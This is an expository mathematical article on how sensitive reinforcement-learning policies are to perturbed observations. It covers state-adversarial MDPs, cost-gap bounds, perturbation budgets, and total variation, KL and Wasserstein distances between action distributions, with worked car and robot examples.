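# How Sensitive Learned Policies Are to Perturbed Inputs: Distances Between Action Distributions, Cost Bounds and Certificates

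## Policies, perturbed observations and expected cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error in an environment. A policy is a rule that gives a probability distribution over actions for each observation. (A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action.) Researchers have trained policies, usually neural networks, to play video games, control robots and drive vehicles. A small change in a network's input can change its output a good deal, so a slightly faulty sensor, or an attacker who alters a few pixels, can make an agent act badly even though nothing in the environment has gone wrong. Policy sensitivity is how far the action distribution moves when the observation moves by a stated amount. Researchers study how to measure that movement and how much it can raise the expected cost of the agent's behaviour.

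Suppose a car steers by a reading of its distance from a wall, and the centre of its lane is two metres from the wall. If the reading is above two metres, the car moves one metre towards the wall. If it is below two metres, the car moves one metre away, and at exactly two metres it goes straight. With correct readings, the car stays in the centre. If every reading is one metre too high, a car in the centre reads three metres and moves one metre towards the wall. It then reads two metres, goes straight, and stays one metre off-centre. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more serious example, in which a car plans its route from wrong GPS coordinates and crashes.

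### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in a state $s$, here the car's true distance from the wall. The agent takes an action $a$, pays a cost $c(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state and action are all one needs to know to give the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. The discounted expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is

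$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where the expectation runs over the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's random transitions.

Suppose the car's cost at each step is its distance from the centre in metres, and $\gamma = 0.99$. A cost of 1 at every step then gives a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this number the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. A car that starts in the centre with correct readings has a total cost of 0. With the biased readings, its cost is 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 99.

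The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of starting in state $s$ and following $\pi$. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards, so $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over $\pi$'s actions in $s$. For the car with correct readings, $Q^\pi$ in the centre is 0 for going straight and 0.99 for moving towards the wall, since the car incurs a cost for one step off-centre and then returns. With the biased sensor, the expected cost is a hundred times as large as for this single wrong move, because the sensor also stops the car from correcting it.

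That difference comes from where the car spends its time. The visitation distribution is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

Averaging the one-step cost over this distribution and the policy's actions gives $(1-\gamma)J(\pi)$. With the biased sensor, the car spends 1% of its discounted time in the centre and 99% a metre off, so its average cost is 0.99 per step and its total discounted cost is 99. Some texts leave out the factor $1-\gamma$. For example, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses state-action frequencies that sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 1, so formulas from the two conventions differ by that factor.

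### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

An ordinary MDP has no place for a wrong reading, because the policy acts on the true state. Zhang and colleagues added one in 2020 with the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). It has one new ingredient, a set $B(s)$ of permitted observations for each true state $s$. A step then goes as follows:

1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
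2. An adversary $\nu$ picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$.
4. The agent pays $c(s,a)$, and the environment moves on according to $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, with the true $s$ in both places.

Here, "adversary" covers both a malicious attacker and measurement error, when the aim is to find how much harm an error of a given size could do. $B(s)$ must be limited, because an adversary free to show anything would make the problem trivial. The usual choice is a ball around the true state. For instance, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) let each coordinate of the observation be wrong by at most $\epsilon$ in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*.

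The adversary changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself, so any loss comes from the agent choosing a poor action, as Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. If, in every state $s$, every observation in $B(s)$ leads to the same action distribution as $s$ itself, the adversary has no effect.

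The older model of imperfect sensing is the partially observable MDP, in which each state produces observations with fixed probabilities. This model suits a noisy sensor with known statistics, but not a worst case, because the worst observation depends on the policy. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, give this as the reason a standard partially observable MDP cannot replace the SA-MDP.

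### The attacked policy

Fix both the policy and the adversary. The agent's behaviour in true state $s$ is then simply a distribution over actions,

$$\pi_\nu(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \nu(s)),$$

and this is itself a policy for the original MDP. If the adversary picks observations at random, with probability $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$ for observation $\hat{s}$, the formula becomes the average $\sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$. Zhang and colleagues use this merging to carry the ordinary theory of MDPs over to the attacked agent. Its value function satisfies the usual recursion, with $\pi_\nu$ where $\pi$ used to be:

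$$V^{\pi_\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \left[c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi_\nu}(s')\right].$$

The car with the biased sensor behaves exactly like a car with a perfect sensor and a policy of driving one metre from the wall. The harm done by the sensor is the difference in cost between those two policies in the same environment. This difference is the cost gap:

$$\text{cost gap} = J(\pi_\nu) - J(\pi).$$

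For the car, the gap is $99 - 0 = 99$. A particular adversary can produce a negative gap, since a random error may push a mediocre policy towards better actions. The largest gap over all permitted adversaries cannot be negative as long as $B(s)$ contains $s$, because an adversary can then leave the observation unchanged.

Merging also splits a hard question into two easier ones: how much a changed input can change the action distribution, and how much a change of that size can affect the expected cost. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, observe that the effect of a changed input on value depends on both the policy network and the environment, while the effect of a changed policy depends on the environment alone. Distances between action distributions bound the cost gap, under assumptions that differ from one distance to another. The action distribution is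 also often much smaller than the input. In an Atari video game, the observation is an image, whereas the action distribution is a list of at most 18 probabilities.

Sun and colleagues also define the set of all attacked policies that an adversary can reach within its budget. This set can be a small part of the space of policies. For example, when the car is one metre from the wall and the reading can be wrong by at most a metre, the reading never exceeds two metres. The car therefore goes straight or moves away, so the adversary cannot make it hit the wall.

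The merged formula assumes an adversary who looks only at the current state. If the adversary also remembers the past, the attacked agent follows a policy with memory. With a fixed set $B(s)$ at each step, remembering the past does not let the adversary raise the expected cost any further. Grand-Clément shows that for any policy with memory, some memoryless policy has the same state-action frequencies and hence the same cost. Here that memoryless policy is an average of $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$ over permitted observations $\hat{s}$, so an adversary without memory can produce it. Memory matters when the adversary has to ration a budget over a whole episode.

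### The worst adversary

For a fixed policy, the worst-case cost $\overline{V}^\pi$ satisfies a Bellman equation, a recursion that ties the cost from one state to the costs from the next:

$$\overline{V}^\pi(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \left[c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \overline{V}^\pi(s')\right].$$

The observation $\hat{s}$ appears only inside the policy, while costs and transitions use the true state $s$. Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at $\overline{V}^\pi$ reduces the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. Repeating this update from any guess therefore converges to the equation's only solution, $\overline{V}^\pi$.

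The proof treats the adversary as the decision-maker in an MDP. The adversary's actions are the observations in $B(s)$, its reward is the cost the agent incurs, and its environment includes the agent's policy. Ordinary MDP theory then implies that a worst adversary exists and that it need not randomise.

In the car example, suppose an adversary has a budget of one metre per step. If the car starts a metre off-centre, the worst permitted reading is "two metres", which keeps the car where it is and costs 1 per step, for a total of 100. If the car starts in the centre, the worst reading sends it a metre to either side, for a total cost of $0.99 \times 100 = 99$. An adversary with this budget can't raise the cost above what a constant bias already produced.

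The recursion matters because an adversary who maximises only the current step's cost can miss the damage entirely. The car's cost at each step depends on its position, not its steering, so such an adversary has no reason to prefer one reading over another. Sun and colleagues make the same point about attacks that only keep the agent from its best current action, since the strongest adversary may lead the agent into a trap over several steps.

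Solving the equation exactly requires known transition probabilities and a state space small enough to enumerate. For larger problems, researchers train an attacker by reinforcement learning against the frozen policy, as Venkatesh and colleagues do. Training may not find the worst adversary, so the true cost achieved by a learned attacker is only a lower bound on the worst-case cost, and an upper bound requires a proof. Choosing a policy is harder than evaluating a given one, because under worst-case observations there may be no policy that is optimal from every starting state.

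### Kinds of perturbation

Random noise and worst-case error of the same size can have very different effects. Suppose the car's reading is wrong by $-1$, 0 or $+1$ metre, each with probability one third, independently at every step. The car repeatedly drifts away and returns, and solving the recursion gives a cost gap of about 50, half the worst-case figure. Results for random noise therefore don't bound the damage an adversary can do. The type of noise also matters. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, offers both Gaussian and uniform noise on observations. Uniform noise stays within a fixed range, but Gaussian noise is unbounded and will occasionally push the observation outside any fixed ball around the true state.

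Budgets come in two forms. A per-step budget $\epsilon$ limits each perturbation separately and renews itself at every step. An episode budget $B$ limits all perturbations together. In Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, the constraint is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$ and $\|\delta_t\|_2$ its Euclidean length. The adversary may spread the budget evenly or spend it all at once. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use the same kind of constraint with other norms.

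With $B = 3$ metres, an adversary can make nine one-metre errors. Making them in the first nine steps keeps the car off-centre throughout those steps and adds about 8.6 to the cost. A single three-metre error, which a per-step budget of one metre forbids, adds only 0.99, because this car never moves more than a metre at a time. In some other tasks, concentrating the budget on a few steps is more effective. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where the actions that matter most are those taken as the ball nears the paddle.

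The per-step and episode budgets are easy to confuse when comparing papers. An error of length $\epsilon$ at each of $T$ steps requires an episode budget of $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$, so one metre per step for 100 steps corresponds to $B = 10$ metres. If $\epsilon$ limits each of $n$ coordinates separately, the corresponding episode budget is $\epsilon\sqrt{nT}$. Over a long episode, a guarantee for $B = 3$ can therefore be much weaker than one for $\epsilon = 1$, even though 3 is the larger number.

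Bounds on the cost gap for perturbed observations do not carry over to changes in the dynamics. An observation error can only make the agent take, in some state, actions that were already open to it, with their usual consequences. If the road is icy, the car's reading is correct but steering has different consequences, so the result may not match that of any attacked policy in the original MDP. Robust MDPs, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, model this case. The agent sees the true state, and the transition probabilities are uncertain within some set. Perturbed actions, where something alters the command between the agent and the environment, are closer to the observation case, and Sun and colleagues also count them as changes of policy.

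### Costs and rewards

Reinforcement learning usually maximises rewards, while control theory usually minimises costs. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a short list of corresponding terms. Setting $c = -r$ turns a reward $r$ into a cost, the adversary's minimum into a maximum, and a lower bound $b$ on reward into an upper bound $-b$ on cost. The cost gap is then the reward lost to the perturbation. In the discounted infinite-horizon setting, adding a constant to every reward leaves the gap unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the gap by ten, so raw gaps from tasks with different reward scales are not comparable.

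Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conversion with a three-state example. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy for clean observations earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. An adversary that can show the policy any of the three states can make it choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its reward to 0. Its cost therefore rises from $-100$ to 0, a gap of 100. A policy that flips a coin in every state has a cost of $-50$ with or without the adversary, so its cost gap is zero, but with clean observations it earns only half as much reward as the first policy.

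## Distances between action distributions

In true state $s$, the policy draws its action from $P = \pi(\cdot \mid s)$ with clean inputs and from $P' = \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$ under attack. A bound on the cost gap starts from a distance between $P$ and $P'$. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) compares ten such distances. Work on policies mostly uses total variation distance (TV), Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) and Wasserstein distance ($W_1$), which can differ greatly. If two policies are deterministic and one always steers 0.05 further left than the other, their $W_1$ is 0.05, their TV is the largest possible and their KL is infinite.

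Below, $P(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. For continuous actions it is a probability density, and the sums become integrals.

### Total variation distance

TV is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P') = \max_E |P(E) - P'(E)| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a) - P'(a)|.$$

An event is a set of actions, such as all steering angles above ten degrees. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, note that the maximum occurs at the set of actions to which $P$ gives more probability than $P'$. $P$ exceeds $P'$ on that set by as much as it falls short elsewhere, so the sum of absolute differences is twice the maximum difference, which is why the formula includes a factor of one half. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no actions in common.

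Suppose a car faces an obstacle and steers left or right with probability 0.50 each, and a perturbed observation changes the probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49. The total variation distance between the two action distributions is 0.01.

A coupling of $P$ and $P'$ is a way to draw two actions $A$ and $A'$ together, so that $A$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $A'$ on its own has distribution $P'$. TV is the smallest probability of $A \neq A'$ that any coupling achieves. In the car example, suppose both cars use the same random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The clean car steers left if $u < 0.50$ and the attacked car steers left if $u < 0.51$, so they act differently only 1% of the time.

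Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, relies on such a coupling. A small model draws a token (a piece of text) $a$ from its distribution $P$, and a large model with distribution $P'$ accepts it with probability $\min(1, P'(a)/P(a))$. The average probability of rejection is $\sum_a \big(P(a) - \min(P(a),P'(a))\big)$, which is the TV between the two models' distributions. *TVP* (2026) uses this identity in its derivations.

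The third description is the one that matters most for costs. Give each action a score $h(a)$ between 0 and 1, and compare the average score under the two distributions. Then

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P') = \max_{0 \le h \le 1} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[h]\big|.$$

Events correspond to scores of exactly 0 or 1, and intermediate scores never do better. Rescaling a cost $c$ to the range from 0 to 1 gives

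$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[c] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[c]\big| \le (\max c - \min c)\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

If steering left costs 3 and steering right costs 8, the one per cent shift changes the expected cost by 0.05, which equals the bound. The bound depends on the cost function only through its range, so the cost can vary irregularly across actions.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence and other f-divergences

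KL is the expected log-ratio of the two distributions,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{P'(a)},$$

with natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. An action with $P(a) = 0$ contributes nothing. If $P(a) > 0$ but $P'(a) = 0$, the KL is infinite.

KL is not strictly a distance, because it is not symmetric and does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The asymmetry makes a reported KL hard to interpret unless the order of the two distributions is given. If $P$ always steers left and $P'$ steers left half the time, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P') = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, but $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)$ is infinite, since $P'$ sometimes takes an action that $P$ never takes. The asymmetry can be large even when both values are finite. For two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.1, KL is about 1.8 with the narrow one first and about 47 with the wide one first.

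Unlike TV, KL is additive over independent components of an action. If a robot's policy draws the command for each joint independently, the KL between two such policies is the sum of the KLs for the separate joints.

TV and KL both belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ and set

$$D_f(P\,\|\,P') = \sum_a P'(a)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(a)}{P'(a)}\right).$$

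The choice $f(t) = t\log t$ gives KL, and $f(t) = |t-1|/2$ gives TV. The $f$-divergences also include the chi-squared divergence, with $f(t) = (t-1)^2$, and the squared Hellinger distance, with $f(t) = (\sqrt{t}-1)^2$. Some robustness certificates use the whole family.

Where $P'(a) = 0$, the ratio $P(a)/P'(a)$ is undefined. *On f-Divergences* (Sason, 2018) gives the standard convention, which replaces that term with $P(a)$ times the limit of $f(u)/u$ as $u$ grows. The limit is infinite for KL and one half for TV. A single action that is possible under $P$ but not under $P'$ therefore makes KL infinite, even if its probability is so small that TV barely changes.

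The members of the family also respond differently to how a change is spread over actions. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten outcomes, treated here as actions. The uniform policy gives each action probability 0.1. A second policy gives 0.6 to one action and 0.1 to each of four others, and a third gives 0.2 to each of five actions. Both have a TV of 0.5 from the uniform policy, but their KLs from it are 1.075 and 0.693, respectively. Moving probability among actions that all stay at or above 0.1 leaves TV unchanged but can change KL.

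For small changes, KL shrinks much faster than TV. Sason shows that if one mixes a small fraction $\lambda$ of another distribution into $P$, every f-divergence with a smooth $f$ shrinks in proportion to $\lambda^2$, provided the probability ratios stay bounded. TV shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$. For the car at the obstacle, the one per cent shift has a KL of 0.0002, and a 0.1 per cent shift has a KL of 0.000002. Behaviour can therefore change by a meaningful amount even when the KL looks negligible.

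f-divergences have a description by test functions too. In the form that Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, $\phi$-Divergences and Binary Classification*, use, it is

$$D_f(P\,\|\,P') = \sup_h \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[f^*(h)]\big\}, \qquad f^*(u) = \sup_t\,\{tu - f(t)\}.$$

Here $h$ can be any function, bounded or not, but the average under $P'$ passes through $f^*$. For KL, $f^*(u) = e^{u-1}$, so large values of $h$ carry an exponential penalty. KL can thus control some unbounded costs, as long as very high costs are rare enough under the reference distribution. Take a clean policy $P$ that is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the cost be the action itself, which has no upper limit. Inserting $h = 1 + tc - \log \mathbb{E}_P[e^{tc}]$ into the formula for $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)$ and choosing the best $t$ gives

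$$\mathbb{E}_{P'}[c] - \mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)}.$$

TV gives no bound at all for this cost, because its range is infinite.

### Wasserstein distance

Every f-divergence depends only on the probabilities of the actions and not on how similar the actions are. A change from steering 10 degrees to steering 11 degrees counts the same as a change from 10 to 90. $W_1$ takes similarity into account through a ground distance $d(a,a')$ between individual actions. One then picks the coupling that keeps the two actions as close as possible on average:

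$$W_1(P,P') = \min_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\big[d(A,A')\big].$$

If we picture $P$ as a pile of earth, $W_1$ is the smallest average distance we must move the earth to form $P'$.

For the car at the obstacle, let steering left be $-1$ and steering right be $+1$, with the ordinary distance between numbers. One per cent of the probability must move a distance of 2, so $W_1 = 0.02$. For actions on a line, Gibbs and Su also give the formula

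$$W_1(P,P') = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F(x) - F'(x)|\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ and $F'(x)$ are the probabilities of an action of at most $x$. In this case $F$ and $F'$ differ by 0.01 between $-1$ and $+1$, and the integral is again 0.02.

By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, $W_1$ also equals a largest difference in expectation,

$$W_1(P,P') = \sup_{h\ \text{1-Lipschitz}} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[h] - \mathbb{E}_{P'}[h]\big|,$$

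where $h$ is 1-Lipschitz if $|h(a) - h(a')| \le d(a,a')$ for every pair of actions. A cost with Lipschitz constant $L$ is $L$ times such a function, so its expectation changes by at most $L \cdot W_1(P,P')$.

### Test functions and costs

Sriperumbudur and colleagues study integral probability metrics, which measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in expectation over a class of functions. The class determines which costs the distance can control. TV controls bounded costs, and $W_1$ controls Lipschitz costs, which cannot jump.

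Neither the class of bounded costs nor the class of Lipschitz costs contains the other. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold is bounded but not Lipschitz, while the distance from the action to a target on an unbounded line is Lipschitz but not bounded. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that TV is the only non-trivial f-divergence that is an integral probability metric, so KL cannot be written as the largest difference in expectations over a class of functions.

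For a sequential task, the function averaged over actions is the Q-function, which includes an action's immediate cost and its later consequences. A bound based on TV therefore requires the Q-function to have a bounded range, and a bound based on $W_1$ requires it to be Lipschitz in the action.

The test class also matters when one can sample a policy's actions but not compute their probabilities. Two finite samples of continuous actions almost never share a value, so the TV between the samples is 1 however similar the policies are. A 1-Lipschitz function, by contrast, must take similar values at nearby actions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that $W_1$ estimated from samples, by solving a linear program, converges to the true value, while the corresponding estimate of TV need not.

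### Inequalities between the distances

Pinsker's inequality bounds TV by KL:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P') \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P')}.$$

TV is symmetric, so the inequality holds for both orders of KL, and the smaller KL gives the tighter bound. The bound is nearly exact for the car at the obstacle, where a KL of 0.0002 gives 0.01. But once KL reaches 2, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative, because TV never exceeds 1.

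The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality still works there:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,P') \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')}}.$$

The Bretagnolle-Huber bound on TV stays below 1 for every finite KL. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) uses whichever of the Pinsker and Bretagnolle-Huber bounds is smaller. According to Sason, Pinsker's is tighter up to a KL of about 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle-Huber is tighter beyond that. An older bound by Vajda is slightly tighter than Bretagnolle-Huber everywhere but has no simple closed form. At a KL of 4, it bounds TV by 0.987 instead of 0.991.

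There is no general inequality in the other direction, as *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls* (2012) notes. If $P'$ drops an action that $P$ takes one time in a thousand, TV can be as low as 0.001 while $\mathrm{KL}(P\|P')$ is infinite. A reverse bound needs a floor on the probabilities. If $P'$ gives every action at least probability $\eta$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P') \le \frac{2}{\eta}\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')^2,$$

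a result from *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019). The floor can't exceed one divided by the number of actions. With the 18 actions of an Atari game, the factor $2/\eta$ is at least 36. With the 100,000 tokens of a language model's vocabulary, it is at least 200,000, and usually far more because most tokens are very unlikely in any given context.

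*Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) examines the relation between KL and TV for a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by cutting off part of its context and measuring how far its output distribution moves. KL was close to proportional to the square of TV, as expected for small changes. The proof of that relation still needs the floor on the second distribution's probabilities. Mixing the second distribution with a uniform one creates a floor, but it can also move the distribution by as much as the mixing weight in TV, so this smoothing does not replace a floor that was already there.

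TV and $W_1$ bound each other when the distances between actions have limits. Let the diameter be the largest distance between any two actions, and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance between two distinct ones. Gibbs and Su prove that

$$d_{\min}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P') \le W_1(P,P') \le \text{diameter}\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P').$$

In any coupling, the distance $d(A,A')$ is 0 when the actions agree and lies between $d_{\min}$ and the diameter when they differ. Averaging over the coupling and then choosing the best coupling for each inequality proves both.

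If every pair of distinct actions is at distance 1, then $d_{\min}$ and the diameter are both 1, and $W_1$ equals TV. This distance is a natural choice for video game buttons, where "fire" is no closer to "left" than to "right". For a car with five steering settings, $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 and 2, $d_{\min}$ is 1 and the diameter is 4, so $W_1$ is between TV and 4 TV.

Both inequalities can be uninformative when the action set is infinite. With continuous actions, $d_{\min}$ is 0, so $W_1$ can be tiny while TV is 1. With unbounded actions, the diameter is infinite, so a small TV doesn't bound $W_1$. For example, if an attack makes the policy take an action 100 units away with probability 0.01, TV is 0.01 but $W_1$ is 1. Robots usually have limits on their commands, which make the diameter finite. Pinsker's inequality and the diameter bound then give $W_1 \le \text{diameter}\cdot\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$,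 so a small KL guarantees that both TV and $W_1$ are small.

The best coupling of two action sequences may make the current action in one depend on future actions in the other, which is impossible for an agent that acts step by step. Beiglböck and Zona (2025), in *Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation*, study a version of TV in which neither sequence may depend on the other's future. For sequences of $n$ steps, its Pinsker bound is $\sqrt{n}$ times the ordinary one, and they show that this constant is the best possible for every $n$.

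### Factors of two

Papers differ on whether the definition of TV includes a factor of one half. Gibbs and Su include it and warn that others don't. Sason, and Beiglböck and Zona, leave it out, so their TV runs from 0 to 2. Beiglböck and Zona therefore write Pinsker's inequality as $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This is equivalent to the version for halved TV, but using a TV value from one convention in a bound written for the other makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

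The formula with test functions is especially easy to misread. *A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022) defines TV as the largest difference in expectation over functions with $\|f\|_\infty \le 1$, where $\|f\|_\infty$ is the function's maximum minus its minimum, so TV lies between 0 and 1. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) uses the same formula, but under the usual meaning of $\|f\|_\infty$ it allows functions with values from $-1$ to 1, which makes the maximum TV 2. The paper nevertheless gives the maximum as 1, which fits the halved convention. Computing a paper's TV for two different deterministic actions shows which convention its definition follows, since the result is 1 with the half and 2 without it.

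### Two Gaussian policies

For continuous control, a common kind of policy computes a mean action from the observation and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a perturbed observation moves the mean by $\Delta$ and leaves $\sigma$ unchanged. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the distances are

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right) - 1, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad W_1 = \Delta.$$

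The formulas for TV and KL are special cases of formulas given by Devroye and colleagues. That $W_1$ equals $\Delta$ follows from its two descriptions. If both policies use the same noise, their actions are always exactly $\Delta$ apart, and this coupling gives $W_1 \le \Delta$. The function $h(a) = a$ is 1-Lipschitz and its expectations under the two policies differ by $\Delta$, so $W_1 \ge \Delta$.

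With a shift of $\Delta = 0.05$, the values are as follows.

| Standard deviation | TV | KL | Pinsker bound on TV | Bretagnolle-Huber bound on TV | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.343 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.627 | 0.05 |
| 0.025 | 0.683 | 2 | 1 | 0.930 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.988 | 12.5 | 2.5 | just under 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 (deterministic) | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 | 0.05 |

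At a standard deviation of 0.1, the shift is half a standard deviation and the two bell curves overlap heavily. For small shifts, TV is close to 0.4 times the shift measured in standard deviations, which gives 0.2 here. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) states this rule for Gaussians in any dimension. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the same shift is five standard deviations and the curves hardly overlap. Pinsker's bound is then 2.5, which is useless because TV is never more than 1. $W_1$ is the same in both cases.

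So a policy can look more sensitive in TV and KL simply because it has less noise. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (Saleh, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2022) points out that KL between Gaussians of equal spread is $W_1^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so it in effect measures the squared shift in units of the policy's own noise. Many policies explore with noise during training and act without it afterwards, which moves them from the top of the table to the bottom row.

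In the bottom row, the distributions have no action in common. TV is 1 and KL is infinite for any difference between the two actions, while $W_1$ is the distance between them. Maran and colleagues show that if a deterministic policy imitates a deterministic expert with a root-mean-square error of at most $\varepsilon$, the expected $W_1$ is also at most $\varepsilon$. But if the imitator is slightly off in every state, the TV is 1 everywhere, however small $\varepsilon$ is. They conclude that guarantees based on f-divergences are vacuous for experts with continuous actions. This is right if either policy is deterministic, but too strong if both are noisy. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, a TV of 0.197 is still informative.

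Modest shifts in each action coordinate can also add up to a large TV when there are many coordinates. If a robot has 16 joints with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each, and every joint shifts by 0.05, the KLs add up to $16 \times 0.125 = 2$. The whole shift has Euclidean length $0.05\sqrt{16} = 0.2$, or two standard deviations, so TV rises to 0.683, the same as for a single joint with the same 0.05 shift and a standard deviation of 0.025.

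### Three hard cases

The distances have to compare the distributions from which the agent actually acts, which may differ from the network's output. If the car that steers left or right around an obstacle draws its action at random, and its probabilities shift from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.49, all the distances are small: TV is 0.01, KL is 0.0002 and $W_1$ is 0.02. That seems right, since the attacked car behaves differently once in a hundred times. If the car instead always takes its more probable action, and the probability of steering left falls from 0.505 to 0.495, the network's output changes by the same 0.01. But the car now steers right instead of left, so TV is 1 and $W_1$ is 2.

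The difference in mean actions cannot replace these distances either, because it can be 0 even when the action distributions differ. A car that steers left (−1) half the time and right (+1) half the time to avoid an obstacle has a mean action of 0, and so does a car that drives straight (0) into it. The TV and $W_1$ distances between their action distributions are both 1.

Cost can rise sharply even when $W_1$ is small. Suppose a robot near a cliff can safely step up to one metre forward, and any longer step makes it fall, which has a cost of 100. The clean policy steps exactly one metre and the attacked policy steps one millimetre further. $W_1$ is 0.001 metres, but the cost rises by 100. The cost jumps at the edge, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and $W_1$ gives no bound. TV is 1, and its bound of $100 \times 1$ equals the actual increase. However, TV would give the same bound in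 the middle of a field, where an extra millimetre is harmless.

If the cost instead rose steadily from 0 to 100 over the first centimetre past the edge, its Lipschitz constant would be 10,000 per metre. The $W_1$ bound would then be $10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$, which is exactly the rise in cost. Noise in the policy lowers the TV bound in a similar way. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the extra millimetre has a TV of 0.004, so the expected cost rises by at most 0.4 even with the sharp edge. However, this noisy robot already falls half the time with clean observations.

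The third hard case is an action whose coordinates have different units, such as a steering angle in radians and a speed in metres per second. Devroye and colleagues note that applying the same invertible map to both distributions leaves TV unchanged, so switching from radians to degrees does not affect it. The same holds for KL. $W_1$ does change, because it depends on the ground distance. A steering difference of 0.1 radians becomes 5.7 degrees, so steering would dominate a distance that adds up both coordinates.

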